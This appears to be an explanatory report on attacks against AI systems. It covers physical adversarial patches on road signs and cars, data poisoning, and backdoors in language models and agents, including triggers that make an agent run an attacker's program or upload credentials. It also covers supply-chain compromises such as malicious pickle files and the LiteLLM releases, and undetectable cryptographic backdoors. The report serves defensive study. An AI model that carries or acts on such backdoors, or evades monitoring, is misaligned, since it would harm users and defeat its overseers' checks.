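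An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign can't set the pixel values that reach the model. Those values depend on the printer's colours, the light, and the camera's distance and angle, so a pattern designed for one photograph may fail in the next.

The usual solution is called expectation over transformation, which *PHANTOM* (2025) describes as the foundation for physical adversarial examples. The attacker looks for the change, δ, that gives the highest average loss over many simulated views:

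average of L(t(x + δ)) over random transformations t

At each step, a program might make 50 copies of the patterned sign, each with a random rotation, size, brightness and colour shift. It calculates the slopes for every copy and changes the pattern in the average direction. Changes that help from only one angle mostly cancel out. Jia and colleagues used the same idea for digital images, varying the brightness and colour balance. In a smaller test on six commercial models, JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%.

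Two early attacks became the standard examples. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif and colleagues used printed eyeglass frames to help the wearer avoid recognition or pass as someone else. They knew the weights of the face-recognition models they attacked with the frames. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), Eykholt and colleagues' RP2 method could make a model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

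RP2 also worked against detectors, which have to find the sign in a street scene as well as name it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives its original success rate as about 63.5%, outdoors and within 30 feet. The attackers knew the weights of the detector in that test. When they transferred the attack to another model, the rate was 18.9%, according to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024).

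More recent attacks use other surfaces. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) describes a pattern on a phone screen that helps the person holding the phone avoid face recognition. The pattern was tested on commercial services and a real camera. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% for camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car. These rates were lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes didn't precisely match the real ones.

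### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) presented what it called the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, a car's sign reader. Wang's group later tested whether such attacks work on cars in general. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 car models from best-selling US brands and drove them at 5 mph past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on a sunny rooftop car park. They used three published attacks designed to hide signs, each built on two public detectors.

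Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, two worked in all three trials and the other 28 never did. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign reader. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

Wang and colleagues suspect that memory is a major reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and a sticker works 90% of the time, independently at each, it will hide the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a fake sign, because one detection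 is enough. A pattern that works 10% of the time at each of the ten moments would succeed on 65% of approaches.

But memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks the group tried on it, and the only car they fooled had memory. The cars' detectors may have differed too much from the public ones.

### From a fooled detector to a fooled vehicle

The rest of a system affects how well tests on the model alone predict whether the whole system will fail. If a content filter acts on a single answer from its model, fooling the model is enough to defeat the filter. In a self-driving car, a tracker combines the model's detections over time, and a planner and a controller then decide how to drive, so fooling the model may not change what the car does.

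Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how often detectors found altered stop signs at each distance, then used those rates in a simulated driving system. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2% against its detector, but none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25 to 35 mph. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker had plenty of chances to register the sign in time.

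This didn't prove the car was safe. When the researchers redesigned the attacks to account for braking distance and the apparent size of the sign, the rate of violations rose by around 70%.

Later simulations also suggest that an error has to last for an attack to succeed. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, 2026) put adversarial patches on simulated pedestrians. A single pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs. Two pedestrians moving in coordination stopped it completely in up to 50% of runs, while two standing still never did.

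Tracking gives little protection if the error is consistent. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern that looks different from different angles. In a single case study, as a car approached the camouflaged object, its estimate of the object's position was wrong by 0.31 metres, then 0.63, then 0.91. The object seemed to be moving into the car's path, and the car braked hard.

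Some newer self-driving designs use one network to turn sensor data into a planned route, which may leave fewer separate checks to correct an error. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested a printed-style patch on planners of this type, using recorded driving data. For one planner, the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%.

Researchers know least about cars that combine several kinds of sensor. If an attack removes an object from the data of a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, a camera may still detect the object. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that combines sensors. *SoK* also warns that combining sensors does not guarantee safety, since an attacker can design attacks for these systems too.

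## How can training data and training workflows be corrupted?

An attacker who can change some of a model's training data can make the model less accurate overall, make it wrong about particular inputs, or give it a backdoor. Backdoors are the hardest for an owner to notice because they stay hidden until the trigger appears in an input. Getting poisoned data into a large training set is easier than researchers once assumed, although the most alarming experiments used fairly small models and simple behaviour.

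### Making the whole model worse

Label flipping, swapping correct labels for wrong ones, is the simplest way to poison a classifier. The classifier's owner can usually see the damage. For example, if a bank's fraud detector suddenly misses twice as many frauds in the records kept for testing, the bank can retrain it on an older copy of the data.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how this kind of damage grows in language models. They compared poisoned and clean models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law:

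increase ≈ C × sᵃ

Here s is the poisoned share of the training tokens, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. A simple argument suggests that a should be 2. Training leaves a model near the lowest point of its loss, where a small change to the parameters in any direction barely raises the loss. A small share of poison shifts the parameters in proportion to s, and the loss rises with the square of that shift, so a tenth as much poison would raise the loss by a hundredth as much.

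The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and they grew with the size of the model. Halder and colleagues suspect that the simple argument fails because of rare, extreme examples, but they could work this out exactly only for a much simpler kind of model. They also poisoned a larger share of the training data than backdoor researchers do, so an attacker with a few hundred documents has good reason to choose a narrower goal.

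### Errors on chosen inputs

An attacker may have a narrower goal, such as making the model get one photograph wrong or give false answers on one subject. ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks* describes a study in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a language model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The models were more likely to make harmful medical errors, though they still did well on standard tests. The attack needed no trigger, so anyone who asked about the affected subjects could get a bad answer.

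An attacker can corrupt training data even when every label is correct. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify a particular photograph of a plane as a "frog". They slightly change the pixels in ordinary photographs of frogs until the network's internal representation of each one is close to that of the plane. A person who checks the pictures still sees frogs and labels them "frog". Training then teaches the network to associate that label with representations close to the plane's. In 2018 Shafahi and colleagues showed that a single altered image could be enough if the victim retrained only the last layer of a network the attacker knew.

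Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, did something similar with text. They told a language model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests concisely. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to favour it. One of the remaining answers was "59°", in reply to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers often named the subject when asked about their favourites, such as their favourite country. With Ronald Reagan as the subject, the attack's success rate was 96% for Qwen3-14B, 74% for Llama-3.1-8B and 6% for Gemma-4-12B, compared with zero after clean training.

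Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that work on the data, and none consistently stopped this attack. The defences included a filter model given an exact description of the attack and another model that paraphrased every answer. But most of their datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, and mixing in clean ones weakened the effect. The share of poisoned answers mattered more than the number, since 2,000 out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

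### How a backdoor forms

The toy fraud detector can learn a backdoor if it has one more input, t. This is 1 when a payment ends in 37 cents and goes to one unusual type of merchant, and 0 otherwise:

z = 0.5a + 2f + wt − 4

In honest data, t is almost useless for predicting fraud, so its weight, w, stays near 0. The gang then gets foreign payments of about $600 into the training data, each with t equal to 1 and the label "genuine". Each one pushes every parameter towards approval. Honest payments push the old parameters back, but they have almost no effect on w, because t is 0 for nearly all of them.

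With a step size of 0.01, the first poisoned payment lowers w by about 0.007. After about 165 poisoned payments, the detector approves a $600 payment with the trigger but still blocks one without it. Adding another million honest payments without the trigger would barely change this.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) made backdoors a major research topic, although *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with a neural-network Trojan in 2013. Gu and colleagues copied some of the handwritten digits in a training set, added a small bright pattern to the bottom right corner of each copy, and labelled it as the next digit up. The trained network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of test digits that had the pattern. Its error rate on ordinary digits was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of a network trained without the altered copies. Part of its first layer had come to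 detect the pattern.

The researchers repeated the attack on a network that detects American road signs, using a yellow square the size of a sticky note as one of the triggers. The network labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. It also misclassified a real stop sign near their office after they put a sticky note on it.

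Retraining the last layers on clean Swedish signs didn't remove the backdoor. The retrained network classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. The trigger lowered the accuracy of a network that had never had a backdoor only from 72.7% to 70.2%. Triggers in text can be words, whole sentences or a writing style, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026).

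### Buying part of a dataset

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could edit the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether an outsider could do so.

Some image datasets contain links to images instead of the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domains have expired since the list was made, and anyone can buy one and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year.

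Researchers bought six expired domains that appeared in the image addresses of each of ten datasets, to see whether people still downloaded the pictures. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on their domains and at least half of its requests were for that dataset. In six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server returned an error each time, so they didn't poison anyone's data.

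They tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. They couldn't change the captions, so they chose images whose existing captions suited the attack. A CLIP model trained on the altered dataset gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label 60% of the time. In another test, they got a safety filter to treat a chosen picture as unsafe in more than 90% of attempts. The domains for these tests would have cost up to $1,000, so the $60 figure covers access to some images but not the attacks they tested.

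The other method was to edit Wikipedia articles just before they were copied into an official snapshot of the site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but many training sets use these snapshots, and a bad edit stays in the snapshot even if someone reverses it minutes later. The snapshot program copied articles in a predictable order. Carlini's group could predict when it would reach most articles to within about half an hour, and about a third of reversals took longer than an hour. They estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles. The estimate doesn't account for limits on how fast one person can edit or the chance of a ban. The group made no edits to test it.

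Both problems have partial fixes. A dataset's makers can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each original file, so that users can reject any picture that has changed. Six of the datasets adopted hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. But websites often resize or re-encode pictures for legitimate reasons. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original images were still online but only 1.1 million still matched, so a strict check would discard 62% of them. Wikipedia could wait a day before finalising each snapshot and include any corrections, which would raise the share of bad edits caught from about 50% to 90%.

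The researchers looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains this way and found none.

### The 250-document experiment

A percentage can be a misleading measure of how much data an attacker must poison. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controlled about 0.1% of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether the number of poisoned documents has to grow with the model.

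Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then hundreds of random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

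The researchers counted the attack as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this didn't protect it.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. For the largest model, the poisoned share was therefore:

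250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

13 billion × 20 = 260 billion training tokens

420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. Under the older assumption of 0.1%, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The toy fraud detector suggests a reason. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so even a large amount of it does little to contradict what the model learns from the poison. Real networks don't separate the effects of clean and poisoned text as neatly. When Souly and colleagues gave an existing model a different backdoor, which switched its output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

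Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach a model and of limited use to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters, and the experiment stopped before the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. That training might have removed the backdoor.

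### From gibberish to commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pre-training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained each model further to act as an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker.

Poisoned documents worked better when they explained in ordinary prose that the trigger called for the command than when they imitated conversations in which the model saw the trigger and gave the command. For example, a programmer's note might say that a certain folder now needed that command. When the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", the prose documents succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 3.2% for the imitated conversations. A prompt counted as a success if the agent gave the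 command at least once in 32 tries.

The file path was a particularly dangerous trigger because a user at the company might type one during normal work. A string of unusual characters, which the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts. The success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest for the file-path trigger.

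However, those results required about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the unusual string, and the agent gave the command on 1.4% of prompts. That was ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment, but the effect was much weaker. This was a single run, but it suggests that useful backdoors need considerably more poisoned documents than trivial ones.

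Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how easily an outsider could place that much text. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. Of about 182,000 pages in a standard web crawl, 3.4% had comments. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of a page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters for a real training set:

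0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

On these figures, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set, which is feasible with automated posting. Getting 500,000 in would take about 380 million attempts. Advertisements didn't work, because the crawler doesn't capture their text.

Graf and colleagues tried to make models prefer one company to another, such as Boeing to Airbus. The poison had much less effect on the finished models than in the agent experiment. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model's preference for the chosen company rose by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Larger models lost more of the effect, whereas in the agent experiment they were more vulnerable. This may be because training data contains plenty of ordinary text about Boeing and Airbus but rarely anything that contradicts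 a secret command. Fine-tuning may also change how a model answers questions about the companies.

Propagandists may already be trying to influence chatbots. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites that aims to get its stories into AI models, and says popular chatbots cite its pages. The chatbots may have found those pages through a web search, so the citations don't show that the network changed any model's weights.

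Better filters could treat comments separately from the main text of a page or give less weight to pages where anyone can post. Rewriting the training text with another model removed the gibberish attack in Graf's tests, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies survived. Filters will probably have similar trouble with the prose documents in the agent experiment, because they look like ordinary technical writing.

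### Looking for a backdoor after training

If poisoned data gets past the filters, the owner can still look for the backdoor in the finished model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used only the weights to find part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. The method failed in all 16 tests against an attacker who knew about it and arranged the training to defeat it.

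Another method samples text from the model without a prompt, since the model may have memorised some of the poison. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. A trigger that is a topic or a tone has no fixed string of words for the model to memorise.

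Monitoring an agent's actions may be easier than finding the trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that secretly uploaded the user's credentials once the computer's date reached 2026. Their monitor, which checked each command before it ran, caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. But every test used the same malicious command, so the result is little evidence of how well the monitor would catch others.

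### Labellers, users and fine-tuning data

Companies often pay contractors to write or label the examples for fine-tuning, so a dishonest contractor has direct access to the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

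The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour the attacker wants to implant. In 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues never got their credential-stealing backdoor to work with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it worked commonly only from about 1,000. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the models that learned the backdoor also stole credentials without the trigger, which would make them easier to catch.

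Owners can have several people label each record and take a majority vote. If 10% of the labellers are dishonest and the bank assigns three at random to each record, dishonest labellers will have a majority on 2.8% of records. Labelling then costs the bank three times as much, and voting doesn't help against poisoned examples whose labels are correct.

Some systems also learn from people's feedback. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that a dishonest person comparing a chatbot's answers could plant a backdoor by preferring the harmful answer whenever the prompt contained a trigger.

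The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and blamed a coordinated attack. Some of Tay's worst posts came from users who told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft didn't explain in its public account how much of the rest Tay had learned from conversations, so it is unclear how far Tay was a case of data poisoning, although people often cite it as one.

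### Federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Each organisation trains a copy on its own records and sends the changes in the weights to a server, which averages them. A dishonest participant can therefore skip the training and send whatever changes it likes.

Suppose ten banks train the toy fraud detector together, and the gang controls one of them. The nine honest banks each propose raising the weight on the amount by 0.01. The gang's bank proposes lowering it by 5.09. The average is:

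(9 × 0.01 − 5.09) / 10 = −0.5

The weight falls from 0.5 to about 0, so the detector no longer uses the size of a payment. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used exaggerated updates like this to plant a backdoor through one participant in a single round of training.

A server can cap the size of each change. With a cap of 0.02, the gang could only reduce the average from 0.01 to 0.007. The server could also use the median, which would stay at 0.01. But a patient attacker can make small changes within the cap over many rounds, and using the median may leave out the update from an honest bank with unusual customers. Some systems encrypt the updates so that the server sees only their total, which protects the participants' privacy but stops the server from checking individual updates.

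Cruder attacks are easier to notice. Gu and colleagues describe an attack by Shen and colleagues on a similar form of collaborative training. Poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify a chosen category 99% of the time. Ordinary testing would expose this attack because it affects every example in the category.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly to protest companies training on their work without permission. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to fill the web with misleading material, and artists who use Nightshade, a tool that subtly alters pictures before they go online. Nightshade works much like the frog example. It can change a picture of a dog so that an image generator learns features of a cat from it, though people still see a picture that matches its caption.

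The evidence that Nightshade works comes from laboratory tests. Its developers at the University of Chicago reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a chosen prompt in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. In 2025 another group published LightShed, a tool that detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and could remove much of the alteration. These tests don't show whether Nightshade has damaged any commercial model, and TechRadar notes that companies filter and clean their data before training.

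Nightshade's developers say their aim is to make unlicensed pictures more expensive to use, not to break models. Screening every picture costs a company something, but once someone has built a good detector, running it is probably much cheaper than paying the artists.

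## How do attacks travel through model files, software and suppliers?

A bank writes only a small part of its fraud detector. Most of the code, and often the model itself, comes from other organisations, and an attacker who compromises one of them may not need to break into the bank. Some attackers put a program in a model file or software package, and the program runs when the bank loads the file or installs the package. Others hide a backdoor in the model's calculations, which ordinary security tools don't scan. For some of these backdoors, there is probably no practical test.

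### What a system takes from others

A typical AI application uses many outside components:

- pretrained weights, often from a public repository such as Hugging Face
- adapters, which are small files of extra weights that adjust a large model for one task
- datasets for fine-tuning and testing
- libraries such as PyTorch, which do the arithmetic, and the many smaller packages they depend on
- serving software, which loads the model and answers requests
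- hosted services, such as a language model that another company runs.

The bank chooses its own suppliers but not its suppliers' suppliers. In March 2026, an attack spread from Trivy, a security scanner, to LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to AI services. LiteLLM's developers checked each release with Trivy. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, their script always installed the newest version without verifying it. When attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, LiteLLM's build system ran it. The attackers then used a stolen credential to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM.

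One victim was Mercor, a startup that provides training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Meta then suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta's data was at risk because of a scanner that Mercor's software supplier used.

### Model files that run code

To save a trained model, a program serialises it, turning the objects in memory into a sequence of bytes. Pickle, Python's traditional format for this, stores both data and instructions for rebuilding the objects. One instruction looks up a function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the file. A harmless file might use these instructions to create an empty table and fill it with weights. An attacker can instead name the function that runs operating-system commands and supply a command that downloads malware.

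The loader follows these instructions before it hands over the finished model, so testing the model afterwards is too late. If the attacker also includes a working model, the bank may notice nothing wrong.

Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that other researchers were still finding more a year later. Two of the models found in 2025 got past Hugging Face's scanner partly because their makers had compressed them in an unusual way. The files were also broken partway through, but the malicious instructions came first, so the loader ran them before it reached the error.

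Weights-only formats prevent model files from running code in this way. A safetensors file has a header listing the name, shape and number type of each table of weights, followed by the numbers themselves, and no instructions for calling functions. PyTorch also has a weights-only mode for older files, which reads pickle but permits only a short list of functions. This mode has been the default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. It offers weaker protection than a format with no instructions, and a flaw in earlier PyTorch versions let a specially made file run code despite it.

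Keras, another machine learning library, lets developers put small Python functions inside a model. Newer versions have a safe mode that blocks such functions. But Smith and Ingram explain that Keras still loads files from version 2.12 or earlier in the old way, so an attacker can get around safe mode by saving a malicious model in the old format.

Smith and Ingram partly blame a shortage of alternative formats, which seems too generous to developers because safetensors was already common when they wrote in 2025. Old files and habits are probably a bigger problem. A safe format protects only the weights file. Some repositories also include Python scripts for building an unusual model, and a user who agrees to run them is trusting the uploader as much as when loading a pickle file.

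### Backdoors added after training

A model file can hold a backdoor even if it contains no malicious code. Anyone who can edit the finished model can add a backdoor without changing the training data.

Some file formats store the model's computation graph, the list of operations that turn an input into an output. The toy fraud detector's graph multiplies the inputs by their weights and adds up the results. A dishonest supplier could add an operation that subtracts 100 from the score whenever the 37-cent trigger is present. The weights would stay the same, and a scanner looking for system commands would find only arithmetic. The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated such backdoors in 2024. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights, not the operations, so the backdoor would probably survive it. But an engineer who compared the graph with the model's published design could spot the extra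 operation.

An attacker can also edit the weights directly. In 2023 Mithril Security, a French company, altered an open language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The altered model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark. The company then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the original developer's. The model gave the false answer without needing a trigger, but the demonstration showed that general tests can miss a narrow edit.

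Converting a model can also activate an attack. Engineers often quantise a model, or round its weights, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram cite research in which this rounding triggered the attack. Suppose the bank rounds its detector's weights to whole numbers. A weight of 0.51 on the amount becomes 1, while a weight of 0.49 becomes 0. If a supplier sets the weight to 0.49, the detector works almost normally in tests, but after rounding it ignores the amount and approves every payment. Real quantisation is much finer, so an attacker has to place many weights near rounding boundaries.

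### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether a careful enough buyer could always find a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly to get the answer it wants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one.

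The first construction works on any model and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The company adds a signature check to the model. The check treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of several amounts, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's answer. Otherwise the model behaves normally.

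The bank can send as many test applications as it likes, but it has practically no chance of including a valid signature. Even with the full weights, the bank can't efficiently find an application on which the two models differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved this, but most modern cryptography depends on it. One obvious weakness of the construction is that Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model.

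Their second construction does hide from such a reader, but it works only for certain simple networks. One of these networks calculates its score as:

z = sum of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the application, written as a list of numbers. The sign of z determines the decision. The numbers in g and b are random and stay fixed, while training sets only the weights w. gᵢ · x means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results.

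The dishonest company first chooses a secret list of numbers, k. It then generates each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an application shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign:

cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

Every term in the sum changes sign, so z does too, and a refusal becomes an approval. The company can use the bank's own data and follow the training procedure exactly, because it tampers only with the random numbers. Distinguishing those numbers from properly generated ones would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newer encryption methods rely on those lattice problems being hard. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar result for a network with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption.

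The second result is weaker than its reputation in some ways. Developers usually train all the layers of a modern network, and it is an open question whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random numbers can survive that. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can also steal the key, k, by subtracting one from the other. The proof concerns how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so it doesn't guarantee that a backdoor of any particular size is safe from a determined auditor.

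Fine-tuning may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding one layer to any network can prevent gradient descent from changing it, although a bank would probably get suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect. The bank could also add random noise to each application several times and average the model's answers. This can neutralise an unknown backdoor if the noise is larger than the secret change. But too much noise makes the model less accurate, and a supplier who knows how much the bank adds can design a backdoor that uses a larger change.

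Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can only poison training labels can't get this kind of protection. If a training procedure can learn a trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with the same procedure and as many examples can learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the poisoning fails. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this argument. The defender still needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and getting them may be the hardest part. The proof also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. But it suggests that a supplier who delivers the weights is potentially more dangerous than an outsider who contributes data.

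### Three earlier routes in

Attackers have compromised AI software packages several times, mostly to steal passwords or computing power rather than to alter models. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software. PyTorch's developers kept a component with the same name in their own package index, but Smith and Ingram explain that the installer gave priority to the PyPI copy. The malicious package sent the attacker usernames, system settings and files from users' home directories. The attack affected people who installed PyTorch's daily test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December. The stable version was not affected.

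In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular package for detecting objects in images. They opened pull requests (proposed code changes) from branches whose names contained commands, which the project's automated build system ran. The resulting releases secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' machines, and the first was available for about 12 hours. The attackers later used a stolen PyPI credential that was still valid to publish two more malicious versions.

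In 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that when a developer deleted a Hugging Face account, someone else could register the name and upload a different model at the old address. Any software that still fetched the model by name would get the new one. In a demonstration, the researchers used this to run code on machines in Google's and Microsoft's AI services. They didn't report any criminal use.

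### LiteLLM, twice

The malicious LiteLLM releases of 24 March 2026 collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the releases were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer period fits the download count better, because LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute would produce only 68,000 in 40 minutes.

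About 258,000 installs would normally occur in 152 minutes, so PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installs automatically fetched the newest version. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run package of the program and everything it needs, specified exact versions of its components and was unaffected.

The number of organisations that lost anything is harder to establish. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* reports that the security company CloudSEK estimated the LiteLLM attack exposed more than 2,500 organisations. CloudSEK stressed that exposure doesn't prove compromise.

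LiteLLM then signed its container images and allowed only one account, tied to an office laptop, to publish releases, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. But on 21 October attackers published another malicious version, 1.107.0.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's investigation. In May an employee put the master key to an experimental internal system in a public repository. The team noticed but never revoked the key. In October the attacker used it to get a credential belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's code repositories, and then the credentials of two engineers. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed its rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release, and the attacker used one stolen credential to trigger the poisoned release and another to approve it.

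The compromised LiteLLM package was on PyPI for under two hours and had about 49,000 downloads. Malicious container images were available for about two and a half hours. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the malware ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. About four and a half hours after the theft, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such access to run AI models at the victim's expense.

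### What the checks prove

A signature proves that someone with access to the signing key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the right person was in control. According to LiteLLM (2026), the company's release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version in October. LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key, so attackers have no key to steal. That alone wouldn't have stopped the October attack, because the attacker used the pipeline itself. Signing a model file has the same limitation, because a vendor can sign a backdoored model.

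A provenance record identifies the source code and build process that produced a file. In March the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's usual process and uploaded directly to PyPI, so a missing record could have revealed the attack if LiteLLM had been publishing such records. In October there was a record, but it listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the genuine "BerriAI/litellm". A program that compared the two names would have caught the extra hyphen, but a person could easily miss it.

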